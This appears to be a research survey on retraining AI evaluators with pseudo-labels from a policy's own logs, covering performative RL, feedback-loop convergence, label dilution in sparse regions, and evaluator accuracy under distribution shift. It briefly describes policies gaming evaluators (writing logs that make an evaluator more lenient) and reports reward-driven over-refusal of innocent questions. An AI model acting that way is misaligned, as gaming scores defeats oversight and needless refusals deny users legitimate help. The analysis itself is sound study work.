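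From the policy's side, retraining the evaluator on the policy's logs changes the reward, so the evaluator acts as an environment that responds to the policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) studies environments where both the rewards and the consequences of actions can depend on the deployed policy. In its simplest example, a policy chooses action a with probability θ and action b otherwise. Action a gives a reward of ½ − εθ and action b gives ½ + εθ. Always choosing b is stable and gives ½ per step. Setting θ = ¼ gives an average of ½ + ε/8 per step, because occasionally choosing a raises the reward for b.

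"Performative Reinforcement Learning" proves that repeated retraining converges to a stable policy if the objective includes a large enough penalty λ, which discourages the policy from concentrating on a few states and actions. The required penalty can be enormous. With ten states, a discount factor of 0.9, a reward sensitivity to the policy of only 0.01, and no effect of the policy on the consequences of actions, the paper's formula requires λ to be above about 76,000. If no single reward exceeds 1, the total discounted reward is at most 10, so the penalty would far outweigh it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it may well be very loose, but it gives little assurance that retraining a language model will converge in practice.

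Later work has extended the result without removing this difficulty. Mandal and Radanović (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, replace the list of separate states with a linear model that suits much larger problems. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) lets the environment depend on its own previous state as well as on the policy, and reaches a comparable condition on λ. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims for the optimal policy instead, because a stable one can be suboptimal. In the evaluator's loop, the optimal policy would be the one that scores highest after the evaluator is retrained on that policy's logs. A policy could get such scores by writing logs that make the evaluator more lenient, so aiming for optimality could be worse than aiming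 for stability.

### Does the theory fit the evaluator's loop?

The most obvious problem is the size of ε, because the distribution map includes an optimiser, which can turn a tiny difference in scores into a complete change of behaviour. Suppose the evaluator scores answer A at 0.70 and answer B at 0.69, and the policy always gives the answer with the higher score. If retraining lowers A's score by 0.02, the logs switch from all A to all B. The closer the two scores are, the smaller the change needed to reverse their order, so no finite ε covers every case.

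Developers often soften this by penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point. If the starting policy writes A and B equally often and the penalty has strength τ, the best policy writes A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(h(A) − h(B))/τ)). At τ = 0.1, the same change in scores reduces A's share of the logs from 52.5% to 47.5%. At τ = 0.001, it reduces A's share from nearly 100% to almost zero. The penalty makes the map continuous, but weakening it to improve the policy further also increases ε.

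The convergence condition from Mofakhami and colleagues can also fail when a policy discovers a new style, because the χ² divergence it relies on becomes very large when a rare kind of output becomes common. If dialogues go from 0.01% of the logs to 50%, the divergence is about 2,500. Scores between 0 and 1 can change by at most 1, so ε must be at least 2,500. With squared error on such scores, M/γ can be 1, which makes the left side of the condition at least 50, but it must be below 1 to guarantee convergence.

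Labelling can also introduce jumps. With hard pseudo-labels, an answer's label flips from 0 to 1 when its score rises from 0.49 to 0.51, and with a confidence threshold of 0.8, an answer gains or loses its label when confidence crosses that value.

The loop may still converge. A guarantee that covers every problem with the same constants requires ε < γ/L, but a particular loop may settle with a far larger ε. For instance, if an evaluator with unlimited capacity trains only on its own hard labels, every score goes to 0 or 1 in a single round and stays there, even though the map jumps at ½. Hardt proves that retraining can converge under arbitrarily strong feedback if part of the label is independent of the model and the loss penalises large scores. Scores between 0 and 1 also can't grow without limit, unlike the model in the mean example, so if an evaluator never settled, its scores would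 have to keep changing within that range.

Perdomo and colleagues also assume a fixed map, so that deploying the same model twice produces the same data. But a policy usually continues training from its previous version, so the same evaluator could lead to different logs in round eight than in round two. Farina and Perdomo extend the result to data that depend on the whole history of deployed models. They guarantee that no single model would have done much better than the sequence of deployed models on the data from all the rounds. This seems the closest fit to the loop so far. However, they rely on low-regret algorithms for convex losses, and a neural network's loss is not convex in its weights. The data in the comparison also include any labels that the evaluator supplied itself.

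Those labels are a problem even if retraining converges. Training on soft pseudo-labels alone leaves any evaluator unchanged, so every possible evaluator is performatively stable. Under squared error, every evaluator is also performatively optimal, because its loss on its own scores is zero. In the mean example, this corresponds to the update θₜ₊₁ = θₜ, with no outside information and ε = 1. If 30% of experts would approve a dialogue, an evaluator that scores it at 0.85 is as stable as one that scores it at 0.3.

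Cross-entropy loss makes performative optimality more selective, but not in a useful way. An evaluator's loss on its own soft labels falls as its scores approach 0 or 1. The loss is 0.67 for an answer scored at 0.6, 0.33 for one scored at 0.9, and zero for one scored at 0 or 1. The performatively optimal evaluators are therefore the ones that score every answer 0 or 1, whether or not any expert would agree with them.

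## What does the evaluator settle on when some of its labels are its own?

In an idealised model from Hardt, retraining an evaluator only on soft pseudo-labels leaves it unchanged, but adding a small share of expert labels is enough to correct it.

### A signal that the model cannot influence

Hardt's example is again a video platform, but this one predicts watch time, which depends partly on the video's quality and partly on the prediction itself. He assumes that when the platform deploys a predictor h, the average label at x is

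αf*(x) + βh(x).

Here f* is the *stable signal* (quality, in this example), α > 0 is its strength, and β is the strength of the feedback. The feedback can be any size, and β is negative when predictions make themselves wrong, as a forecast of light traffic can by drawing more drivers onto the road.

Each round of retraining minimises squared error plus a penalty of δ times the squared score. If the average label at x is m, the best score s at x minimises

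(s − m)² + δs².

Setting the derivative to zero gives s = m/(1 + δ), so the next predictor is

hₜ₊₁(x) = (αf*(x) + βhₜ(x)) / (1 + δ).

The predictor stops changing when h = αf*/(1 + δ − β), and each round of retraining multiplies its difference from this fixed point by β/(1 + δ). Retraining therefore converges from every starting point if and only if |β| < 1 + δ.

The earlier example of estimating a mean, with ε = 1.5, fits this model if f* = 1, α = 1 and β = 1.5. Without a penalty, the estimate grew by more in every round. Setting δ = 1 halves each new estimate, so the distance to the fixed point shrinks by a quarter per round and retraining converges to 2. With δ = 3, it converges faster, to 0.4. A large enough penalty always makes retraining converge because it divides each new score by more than the feedback multiplies it. But the final value depends on the penalty, and neither 2 nor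 0.4 is the true signal of 1. Retraining recovers f* times some constant, so it ranks the videos correctly by quality but may get their watch times wrong.

Unlike the sensitivity ε in the theorem by Perdomo and colleagues, Hardt's β measures only how the average label at a given x responds to the score at x. A policy's sudden switch from one answer to another therefore doesn't prevent convergence, as long as no answer disappears completely and no new one appears.

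### Expert labels as the stable signal

Hardt applies the model to language models trained on a mixture of real text and their own output. He does not discuss evaluators; we apply the model to them here.

Let the *expert weight* a be the share of training weight at x that comes from expert labels. The remaining 1 − a comes from soft pseudo-labels. Experts rarely label the same answer as the evaluator does, so x has to stand for a kind of output, such as dialogues about medicine, that the evaluator scores alike. The average label is then af*(x) + (1 − a)h(x), which is Hardt's formula with α = a and β = 1 − a. Without a penalty, the next score is

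hₜ₊₁(x) = af*(x) + (1 − a)hₜ(x).

The fixed point is af*/(1 − (1 − a)), which equals f*. The expert weight a cancels out, so the evaluator eventually settles on the experts' average judgement for any constant a above zero. Suppose 30% of experts would approve a typical dialogue, but the evaluator scores it at 0.85. If experts supply a tenth of the training weight, the score falls to 0.80 after one round, 0.49 after ten and 0.37 after twenty. If a is zero, the score stays at 0.85.

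This is because a soft pseudo-label repeats the current score, which slows correction but doesn't move the score towards a wrong value. Even a weak influence from expert labels therefore corrects the score eventually. Pseudo-labels are useless in this model, since the evaluator would reach f* in one round without them. The benefit that He and colleagues measured comes from generalising between different outputs, which the model leaves out because it treats each kind of output separately.

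### What a penalty costs

The feedback strength 1 − a is never above 1, so soft pseudo-labels don't need a penalty to converge if there is any expert weight at all. Developers often have other reasons to penalise large scores, such as preventing overfitting. With a penalty, the evaluator settles on

af*(x) / (a + δ).

The table shows what this does when δ = 0.05.

| Expert weight a | Share of the expert value that remains | Score when 90% of experts approve |
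|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 91% | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 67% | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 17% | 0.15 |

This penalty lowers a score by only about 5% in a single round. When experts supply all the labels, each round starts from their full value, so the loss stays at about 5%. But pseudo-labels carry the lowered score into the next round, where the penalty lowers it again. To keep at least 90% of the expert value, δ must be at most a ninth of the expert weight a, or about 0.001 when a = 0.01.

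The damage depends on what a score of zero means. If scores are probabilities of approval, the penalty makes an excellent answer look terrible when few experts have labelled answers like it. Developers could instead measure scores from ½, so that the penalty pulls scores towards ½, which represents uncertainty. An answer that 90% of experts approve would then settle at 0.57 when a = 0.01, and one that 30% approve would settle at 0.47. This is less misleading, but the scores would give the policy little incentive to produce the better answer.

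### When only the ranking matters

For some uses, the scale of the scores doesn't matter. A procedure that picks the highest-scoring of 64 answers makes the same choice if every score is six times too small. Hardt proves a separate result for this case, in which the platform rescales its predictor after every round.

Picture a predictor as an arrow. Its direction represents the relative sizes of the scores, and its length represents their overall scale, measured as the root of the average squared score on a fixed distribution of inputs. Before each deployment, the platform rescales the arrow to length 1. Retraining then adds an arrow of length α that points towards f* and an arrow of length β that points the way the deployed predictor did, so the sum points closer to f* than the old predictor. If φₜ is the angle between the deployed predictor and f* in round t, then

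tan(φₜ/2) ≤ (β/(α + β))ᵗ · tan(φ₀/2).

This holds for any positive α and any β of zero or more, unless the first predictor points in exactly the opposite direction to f*. Strong feedback only slows convergence. If the feedback is nine times as strong as the signal, an initial angle of 60 degrees still falls to at most 23 degrees after ten rounds.

In the evaluator's loop, α + β = 1, so the factor is 1 − a with or without rescaling. Rescaling therefore gives no speed advantage when soft pseudo-labels are the only feedback. Rescaling would help if the labelling process exaggerated the evaluator's scores enough to push β above 1.

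The scale does matter to a policy that is penalized for moving away from its starting point, because that penalty is weighed against the score. At a = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, every score is a sixth of its expert value, which has the same effect on the policy as making the penalty six times stronger. Confidence thresholds also depend on the scale. An answer that 90% of experts would approve gets a score of 0.15, so an evaluator with a threshold of 0.8 would label it a confident "no".

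Even the ranking is reliable only among outputs with the same expert weight. With the same penalty, an ordinary answer that 30% of experts approve settles at 0.27 if a = 0.5, well above the 0.15 for an excellent answer of a kind that experts have hardly labelled. Multiplying all the scores by the same number cannot correct the order.

### The same shrinkage in self-distillation

Theorists have studied a closely related loop called *self-distillation*, in which a model predicts labels for its training inputs and a fresh copy trains on those predictions. Much of this theory concerns kernel regression, which predicts an example's label from the labels of similar examples, with a penalty λ that usually favours smooth functions. The predictions can be split into independent patterns, and each fit multiplies each pattern by d/(d + λ). Roughly, d is large for broad patterns shared by many examples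 and small for patterns supported by only a few.

In *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020) use the original labels only for the first fit. They prove that every later round shrinks the predictions further, with the weak patterns fading fastest, until every prediction is zero. A model that fits its labels perfectly instead reproduces itself in every round, as does an evaluator with a = 0 and no penalty.

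Borup and Andersen (2021), in *Even your Teacher Needs Guidance*, keep the original labels in every round, with a constant weight α. They prove that endless self-distillation then gives the same result as a single fit to the original labels with the larger penalty λ/α. A pattern therefore keeps a share d/(d + λ/α) of its original size. If d = 1, this is the formula a/(a + δ) with α for a and λ for δ. The table applies both results to a strong and a weak pattern, with λ = 0.2 throughout.

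| Training | Strong pattern (d = 1) | Weak pattern (d = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| One fit to the original labels | 83% | 33% |
| Five fits, original labels only in the first | 40% | 0.4% |
| Endless fits, original labels at 25% weight | 56% | 11% |

Keeping the original labels prevents the collapse but not the shrinkage. In the kernel results, weak patterns shrink more than strong ones even though the original labels have the same weight everywhere, an effect missing from Hardt's constant-coefficient model. An unusual style that appears in few training examples would probably form a weak pattern, so a complexity penalty could erase what the evaluator has learned about that style before it erases stronger patterns.

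Some shrinkage can be useful, since weak patterns are often noise. When Mobahi and colleagues fitted a curve to 11 noisy points, self-distillation improved the fit at first and then made it too flat. The test accuracy of their image classifiers also rose over the first rounds and later fell. Borup and Andersen fitted a similar curve, using extra labelled data to choose the best α at each step, and the fit hardly changed after the first step of self-distillation. If this carries over to evaluators, most of the benefit would come early, and further rounds would mainly add risk.

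In both papers the inputs stay the same, but the loop produces new logs. In *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression*, Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026) study a single round in which a student model trains on new inputs labelled by a teacher model. The student can turn out better or worse than the teacher. In ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients), a suitable weighted combination of the two models' predictions almost always beats the teacher.

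The best weight on the student can be negative. For example, if the teacher's score is 0.5 and the student's is 0.4, a weight of −1 on the student and 2 on the teacher gives 0.6. This would make sense if the penalty had already made the teacher's scores too small. Dang and colleagues prove that a small independent set of labelled examples is enough to find the right weight, but no amount of unlabelled data is. This is because the unlabelled inputs and the teacher's outputs look the same whether the scores are too small or too large.

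### Where the assumptions fail

The convergence to f* assumes unlimited data, but expert labels are the scarcest data in the loop. If every round reuses the same ten expert labels on dialogues and three of them are approvals, the evaluator settles on an approval rate of 0.3, even if a larger panel of experts would have approved a different share. The standard error of that estimate is about 0.14, and more rounds do not reduce it because they add no new expert labels.

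The logs are finite too, so each retrained evaluator differs a little from its target by chance. Its pseudo-labels then make that random error part of the next target. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) analyses models that train only on samples from their predecessor and finds that every generation adds another error term of the same size. Expert labels make old errors fade, so if each round adds an independent random error with variance v, the total variance settles at v/(1 − (1 − a)²), which is about 1.3v when a = 0.5 and 50v when a = 0.01. *Model Collapse Demystified* (Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe, 2024) derives formulas for this kind of degradation in regression and proposes adapting the strength of the penalty to limit it. So the best penalty with limited data may not be zero, even though a penalty distorts the scores.

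When an evaluator has limited capacity, the policy again influences where the evaluator's scores settle. Suppose an evaluator is too small to distinguish two kinds of answer and gives both the same score. Experts approve 90% of one kind and 30% of the other, and the expert weight is the same for both. The score settles at 0.60 if the two kinds are equally common, but at 0.36 if the policy writes the worse kind nine times out of ten. The frequencies cancelled out in Hardt's derivation only because the model could fit each score separately.

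Hard labels do more damage. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) describes hard labels as the dominant choice in that field, so the assumption of soft labels often fails in practice. In the earlier example, 30% of experts approve the dialogue and the evaluator scores it at 0.85. Its hard label is 1, so the next score is 0.3a + (1 − a), or 1 − 0.7a. At an expert weight of a = 0.5, this is 0.65, which rounds to 1 again, so the score stays at 0.65 permanently. The evaluator's verdict changes only if the expert weight is above 71%, whereas with soft labels any weight above zero would be enough.

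An evaluator that starts with the correct score can also end up wrong. If it correctly scores the dialogue at 0.3, rounding gives a pseudo-label of 0, and at a = 0.5 the score settles at 0.15. *Prediction Aided by Surrogate Training* (2024) identifies the same bias in a single round of training. Even if a perfect model generates the labels, rounding them makes the next model's probabilities wrong, whereas drawing each label at random with the model's own probability preserves them. In a less idealised setting, Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which one round of training on hard labels doubles a linear classifier's loss even though the inputs have not changed. They also prove that if the inputs stay the same, T rounds can multiply the loss by at most T + 1.

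*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives a bound on the bias that builds up when training keeps adding errors in the same direction. In its model, humans label m new examples in each round and the current model labels k, all drawn from the same kinds of input. If training makes a model's labels more biased than its training data by at most some fixed amount, the total bias never exceeds (m + k)/m times that amount. This multiplier is one over the human share of new labels, so a bias of half a percentage point per round could grow to 50 points if humans supply 1% of the new labels.

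Taori and Hashimoto illustrate the effect of how a classifier chooses labels with pictures of health workers who could be doctors or nurses, two thirds of them labelled "nurse". A classifier that always gives the likelier label would label every new picture "nurse", so the share of nurses in the data would rise. If it instead labelled a random two thirds of new pictures "nurse", the share would stay the same.

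The remaining assumption is that the same kinds of output appear in every round. If the policy stops writing dialogues and no labelled ones remain in the training set, nothing in the data constrains their score, and it can change as a side effect of training on other outputs. If the policy starts using a style that no expert has labelled, the expert weight for that style is zero. The evaluator's first score for it is then extrapolated from other styles, and soft pseudo-labels will preserve that score until an expert labels an example.

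## Why are errors hardest to correct where expert labels are sparse?

A *sparse region* is a kind of output with few or no expert labels. Hardt's idealised model implies that soft pseudo-labels eventually let the evaluator reach the right score if experts have labelled even a few examples in the region. This can take hundreds of rounds, because the policy's logs may outnumber the expert labels by hundreds to one.

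### The policy dilutes the expert labels

So far, the expert weight a has been a constant. If every training example counts equally, the expert weight in region x in round t is

aₜ(x) = n(x) / (n(x) + mₜ(x)),

where n(x) is the number of expert labels there and mₜ(x) is the number of logs. This formula is our own, but it fits a version of Hardt's model in which the coefficients differ from one x to another. With soft pseudo-labels and no penalty, each round multiplies the error at x by 1 − aₜ(x), so each region corrects its error at its own speed. The policy affects that speed, because every extra log in a region adds another copy of the evaluator's own score to the average label.

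In the running example, the evaluator has 990 expert labels on ordinary answers and 10 on dialogues. Experts approved 3 of those 10 dialogues, and we assume they would approve 30% of all dialogues. We also assume that the evaluator's first score for dialogues, before it had those labels, was 0.70. In each round, the developers keep all the expert labels and replace the previous round's logs with 9,000 new ones. For now, the evaluator has a separate score for each style.

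| Style | Share of logs | Expert labels | Logs | Expert weight | Rounds to halve an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 10% | 10 | 900 | 1.1% | 63 |
| Dialogue | 90% | 10 | 8,100 | 0.12% | 562 |
| Ordinary | 90% | 990 | 8,100 | 10.9% | 6 |
| Ordinary | 10% | 990 | 900 | 52% | 1 |

After 20 rounds, the score for dialogues is 0.62 if they make up 10% of the logs and 0.69 if they make up 90%. With one round a month, halving the error at 90% would take 47 years. As the policy switches from ordinary answers to dialogues, expert labels lose weight on dialogues, where the evaluator is wrong, and gain weight on ordinary answers, where it already has plenty of labels.

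The loop corrects overestimates more slowly than underestimates because unlabelled logs dilute the expert labels most in styles the evaluator overrates. If a penalty of strength τ keeps the policy close to its starting point, the frequency of an answer depends exponentially on h(x)/τ. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this exponential tilting. At τ = 0.1, a score that is 0.4 too high makes dialogues in a style about 55 times as common, relative to other answers, as the correct score would. A score that is too low makes them rarer, so the ten expert labels make up a larger share of the training data for that style and correct the error sooner.

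If the number of logs per round is fixed, the expert weight for dialogues can't fall below 10/9,010, so the score eventually reaches 0.30. If the number keeps growing, the score may never get there. For language models retrained partly on their own output, Hardt proves that the initial error disappears only if the shares of real data in successive rounds add up to infinity, or if some round uses only real data. The same condition applies to the expert weight aₜ(x). For example, if the logs contain 90 dialogues in the first round and the number doubles each round, while experts add no labels, the expert weights are 10%, 5.3%, 2.7% and so on, which add up to only about 0.21. About 81% of the initial error is permanent, and the score never falls below 0.62.

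Raising the weight of expert labels across the whole dataset still leaves errors slow to correct where those labels are sparse. Xu and colleagues gave true labels 60% to 80% of the combined weight when they trained personal evaluators. At 60%, each expert label in the running example would count 13.5 times as much as a log. But if 90% of the logs are dialogues, the ten expert labels on dialogues would have only 1.6% of the weight for that style, and halving the error would take 42 rounds. Spreading the 1,000 expert labels across styles in the same proportions as the logs would work better. Even without extra weight, experts would then supply 10% of the labels in both styles, and errors would halve about every seven rounds.

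Dilution also makes penalties on large scores more harmful. With a penalty of δ = 0.001, the score for dialogues settles at 92% of the expert value when dialogues make up 10% of the logs, but at 55% when they make up 90%. A developer who tested the penalty before the policy changed its style would probably have thought it was harmless.

### Rounding and thresholds

With hard labels and no threshold, every logged dialogue gets the label 1. The score jumps from 0.70 to 0.99 in one round and stays there. Experts would have to label more than 2,250 dialogues to bring the score below ½ if the logs contain 900, and more than 20,250 if they contain 8,100.

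A confidence threshold of 0.8 can prevent this. If the evaluator scores dialogues at 0.70, it doesn't label them, so it retrains on only the ten expert labels for that style and its next score is 0.30. That score means 70% confidence that experts would reject a dialogue, which is still below the threshold, so the logs stay out in later rounds too. But if the first score was 0.85, every logged dialogue enters the training data with the label 1 and the score rises to 0.99. Assuming 900 dialogues in the logs, the error then persists unless experts label more than 360 dialogues, which would bring the score below 0.8 and remove the logs from the training data.

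Whether the threshold helps therefore depends on the first score, which the evaluator produced before any expert had labelled a dialogue. Scores can also vary within a style. Suppose the first evaluator gives dialogues 0.70 on average, but 25 of the 900 score at least 0.8 and none scores 0.2 or less. Those 25 are added to the training data as approvals. The experts approved 3 of the 10 dialogues they labelled, so the average label is now 28/35, or 0.8. If the retrained evaluator gives every dialogue that average, all 900 pass the threshold in the next round.

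Keeping the logs out of training can also cause errors. *LEASE* notes that selecting only confident pseudo-labels can narrow the training data and make the reward model less accurate. Here, the score would depend only on the ten expert labels. If experts would approve 30% of all dialogues, there is a 38% chance that they approve two or fewer in a sample of ten. The score is then 0.2 or lower, so the evaluator is at least 80% confident that experts would reject any given dialogue, and in the next round it labels every dialogue 0. With 100 expert labels, the chance of a score this low would be under 2%.

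### What labels on other outputs can do

Real evaluators use the same parameters to score every style, so training them on ordinary answers also changes their scores for dialogues.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, studied how such changes spread in two kinds of reward model. An *explicit* reward model adds a final layer that turns a language model's internal representation of an answer into a score, and a label mainly affects answers with similar representations. An *implicit* reward model derives the score from the probability that the language model gives to the answer. The exact words matter more in this kind, and raising the score of one answer can lower the score of another with the same meaning.

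For an explicit model that trains only its final layer, the effect is easy to calculate. If v(x) is the representation of answer x, a training step on a comparison changes the score of any other answer z in proportion to

v(z) · (v(winner) − v(loser)).

A dialogue's score rises if its representation is more similar to the winner's than to the loser's. That helps if the similarity reflects quality, but it could just as easily reflect length or politeness.

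Even a weak influence from other labels can decide where the loop settles. Suppose that retraining gives dialogues a score made up of a share 1 − k of the average label on dialogues and a share k of the average label on ordinary answers, which is already correct. If experts approve a share p of ordinary answers and a share q of dialogues, the score for dialogues settles at

(k·p + (1 − k)·a·q) / (k + (1 − k)·a),

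where a is the expert weight for dialogues. Take k = 0.05, p = 0.60 and q = 0.30. If all the labels came from experts, the score would be 0.315, which is nearly right. With ten expert labels and 900 logs, it settles at 0.55, and with 8,100 logs at 0.59. The ordinary answers pull the score up a little in each round, the pseudo-labels carry the result into the next training set, and the ten expert labels are too few to pull it back. Even an evaluator that starts at the correct 0.30 drifts up to these values.

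The same influence is useful when dialogues and ordinary answers deserve the same score. If experts approved 30% of ordinary answers too, the error on dialogues would halve every 11 rounds instead of every 63. Hardt's most general result covers feedback between different inputs and guarantees convergence if that feedback is weak enough, but it doesn't guarantee that each score converges to expert judgement.

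Training on one kind of output seems to have misled some reward models about another. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes experiments in which policies trained mainly to be harmless refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, while a separate one penalised them. The problem didn't arise on a second dataset, where the questions were harmful and refusing was correct. The reward model used in training had probably learned that refusing is good without learning which questions it should apply to.

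Reward models for robots provide a similar example. *Position* (2026) reports that every model tested kept raising its score during a video, even while the robot was failing. It attributes this to the models relying too heavily on signs of progress that accompany success in their training data, and recommends adding examples of failure.

### Styles that no expert has labelled

A newly discovered style violates Hardt's condition of *common support*, which requires the same kinds of output to appear in every round. The evaluator must therefore extrapolate its first score for that style from answers in other styles.

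A language model gives every possible text some probability, so in theory the condition always holds. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) relies on this fact to reuse old labels for a new policy. In practice, a style with a probability of one in a billion is very unlikely to appear among 9,000 logs or 1,000 expert labels.

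Once the policy writes dialogues in every round, the logs include them, but without expert labels the evaluator still has no stable signal to learn from. Training on soft labels alone preserves its first score, while hard labels push a score of 0.70 to 1. A threshold of 0.8 excludes these logs, but no expert labels replace them, so the score still depends only on other training. A penalty on large scores slowly reduces the score to zero, regardless of how experts would rate the dialogues.

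Hardt's analysis of language models excludes this case by assuming that real text makes up the same share of the data in every context. For an evaluator, that assumption would hold only if experts labelled outputs in the same proportions as the policy produced them, including outputs in any style it had just started producing.

### How accurate are evaluators on unfamiliar outputs?

Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that evaluators are often much less accurate on unfamiliar outputs, so preserving an evaluator's first scores for a new style can preserve many errors. Few of these tests, however, count how many labels the evaluator had for each kind of output.

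Even a change of wording can cause errors. *reWordBench* (2025) rewrote the questions and answers of RewardBench, the standard test that He and colleagues used. Accuracy fell substantially for small and large reward models, including those that generate a verdict as text. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trained reward models to resist such changes, and its best ones scored 72.7% and 69.8% on the rewritten test. They beat standard models on that test but were about as accurate as those models on familiar data, so a test on familiar data would not have revealed the difference.

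Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models on the same set of comparisons, using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The explicit models performed better when answers were paraphrased or translated, but the implicit models did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. So an evaluator that scores reworded answers well may still fail on a new subject.

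The loss of accuracy varies greatly from task to task. In the simulated robot tasks in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), a standard reward model correctly ranked 83% of unfamiliar pairs when the task was to place an object, but only 54% when it was to pick one up. Guessing would give 50%. In *DualEval* (2026), a public reward model agreed with human votes on 70.8% of mathematics pairs and 57.3% of coding pairs, though the coding result is barely distinguishable from guessing because there were only 195 pairs. Some of these differences may come from task difficulty rather than a lack of labels.

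In the retraining loop, the evaluator's accuracy matters most on the policy's own outputs. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the term *reward-model generalization gap* for the difference between accuracy on the training distribution and accuracy on the optimised policy's outputs. Ackermann and colleagues show this gap in a toy problem where a policy chooses a point on a plane and a very small network scores it. The network ranked points from the starting policy well, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy moved, and the true reward rose at first and then fell. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) suggests another reason to expect this in language models. As a policy improves, its answers become closer in quality and so harder for evaluators to tell apart.

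Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained judges of creative writing and compared their accuracy on human-written stories with their usefulness for training a policy. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on these stories, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, judges that answered directly produced policies with a higher peak rating. The reasoning may not be the cause, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. The ratings came from a larger learned judge that agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of held-out human stories. As Raychev and colleagues point out, this doesn't establish that it agrees with people about stories written by an optimised policy, so the ratings used to compare the policies may also be wrong.

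There is also evidence that an evaluator can stay accurate as the policy changes. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a small policy on mathematics problems with an evaluator that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. They calibrated the evaluator on 1,024 labelled answers from other models and then left it unchanged. On 25,600 answers from the policy as it trained, the average gap between the estimated probability and the actual share of correct answers was 7.4 percentage points. The gap was 14.1 points for a judge that was built on the same language model but used its ordinary word probabilities. The policy improved about as much as one trained with the answer key.

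Agnihotri and Kapoor work for the company that built the evaluator, and they trained the policy for only 100 steps. The labelled answers came from the same type of problem, so this region was not very sparse. When they trained the policy only on problems it had mostly failed before training, the evaluator became overconfident. It gave answers an average 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were. The calibration uses the same two parameters for all problems, so it can't lower scores on hard problems without also lowering equal scores on easy ones.

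Few experiments directly test whether pseudo-labelled logs help an evaluator keep up with a changing policy. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (2024) proposed retraining the reward model on the policy's samples without new human labels. Ackermann and colleagues tested a version that adds artificial preference labels to those samples. They compared it with an unchanged reward model and with their own method, which retrains on the original labels but gives more weight to answers the current policy is more likely to write. A larger reward model was used in place of human experts, both to label the original data and to judge the final answers. The table shows how often the larger model scored the policy's answer above a reference answer.

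| Task and policy | Reward model unchanged | Retrained with artificial labels | Retrained on reweighted original labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 57.1% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 72.8% | 89.6% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 23.6% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 60.8% | 69.5% |

Artificial labels did worse than no retraining in three of the four cases, but this is weak evidence against them. Only the first row averages several runs, and its results for artificial labels varied widely. Ackermann and colleagues also wrote their own version of the artificial-label method because they found no public code. Reweighting's advantage may be smaller than it looks, because their reweighting method also lets the policy move further from its starting point. In a single-run comparison on summaries, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6%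 to 67.5%, while the full method reached 71.7%.

The mix of answers can matter as well as their labels. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) trained reward models on pairs that matched the best of four responses with a random one. Adding high-scoring responses to the pool substantially lowered the reward model's accuracy, while adding low-scoring ones raised it. The original responses already scored about as well as the preferred answers in the test, so the pool had too few examples like the rejected ones. A policy trained to score well will probably shift its logs in the same harmful direction, toward high-scoring responses.

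## Do the assumptions behind semi-supervised learning hold for outputs that an optimiser produced?

Semi-supervised learning usually assumes that unlabelled examples form groups whose members share a label. A policy trained on an evaluator's scores can blur those groups by making its bad answers more like the ones that score well. The assumption is probably fairly safe in fields where someone can check the outputs, such as programming, but much weaker in fields where experts judge answers as a whole.

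### What self-training assumes

Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien (2006), in *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning*, state more precisely the idea that similar examples deserve similar labels. The *cluster assumption* is that examples in the same cluster are likely to belong to the same class, though a class may have several clusters. For an evaluator, this means that a group of similar answers should be mostly good or mostly bad.

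The *low-density assumption* is that the boundary between classes runs through a region where examples are rare. For instance, a shape halfway between a handwritten 0 and 1 would be a very elongated zero, which people seldom write. Chapelle and colleagues explain that this assumption is equivalent to the cluster assumption, because a boundary through a dense region would cut a cluster in two.

Self-training uses these assumptions even if the developer never states them. An evaluator with a limit on its weights can't jump from 0 to 1 at the boundary, so outputs near the boundary get scores near ½. With hard labels, each of those outputs adds to the loss, and training can reduce the loss by moving the boundary to a place with fewer outputs. Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, describes this kind of training as equivalent in effect to *entropy minimisation*, a method that Grandvalet and Bengio (2004)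 proposed in *Semi-Supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*. It penalises uncertainty on unlabelled examples directly. For yes-or-no labels, the penalty on each output is

−h(x) log h(x) − (1 − h(x)) log(1 − h(x)),

which is the evaluator's cross-entropy loss on its own soft labels, and so falls as scores approach 0 or 1. Grandvalet and Bengio report that adjusting the weight of the unlabelled data gives some protection when the cluster assumption fails. To use that protection, a developer needs enough expert labels to notice the failure.

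Neither method suits questions on which experts disagree, because both push scores towards 0 or 1 even when the correct score for every answer in a cluster is 0.6. An average expert judgement is a continuous quantity, and Chapelle and colleagues doubted how useful the underlying assumption was for predicting such quantities.

### When does unlabelled data help?

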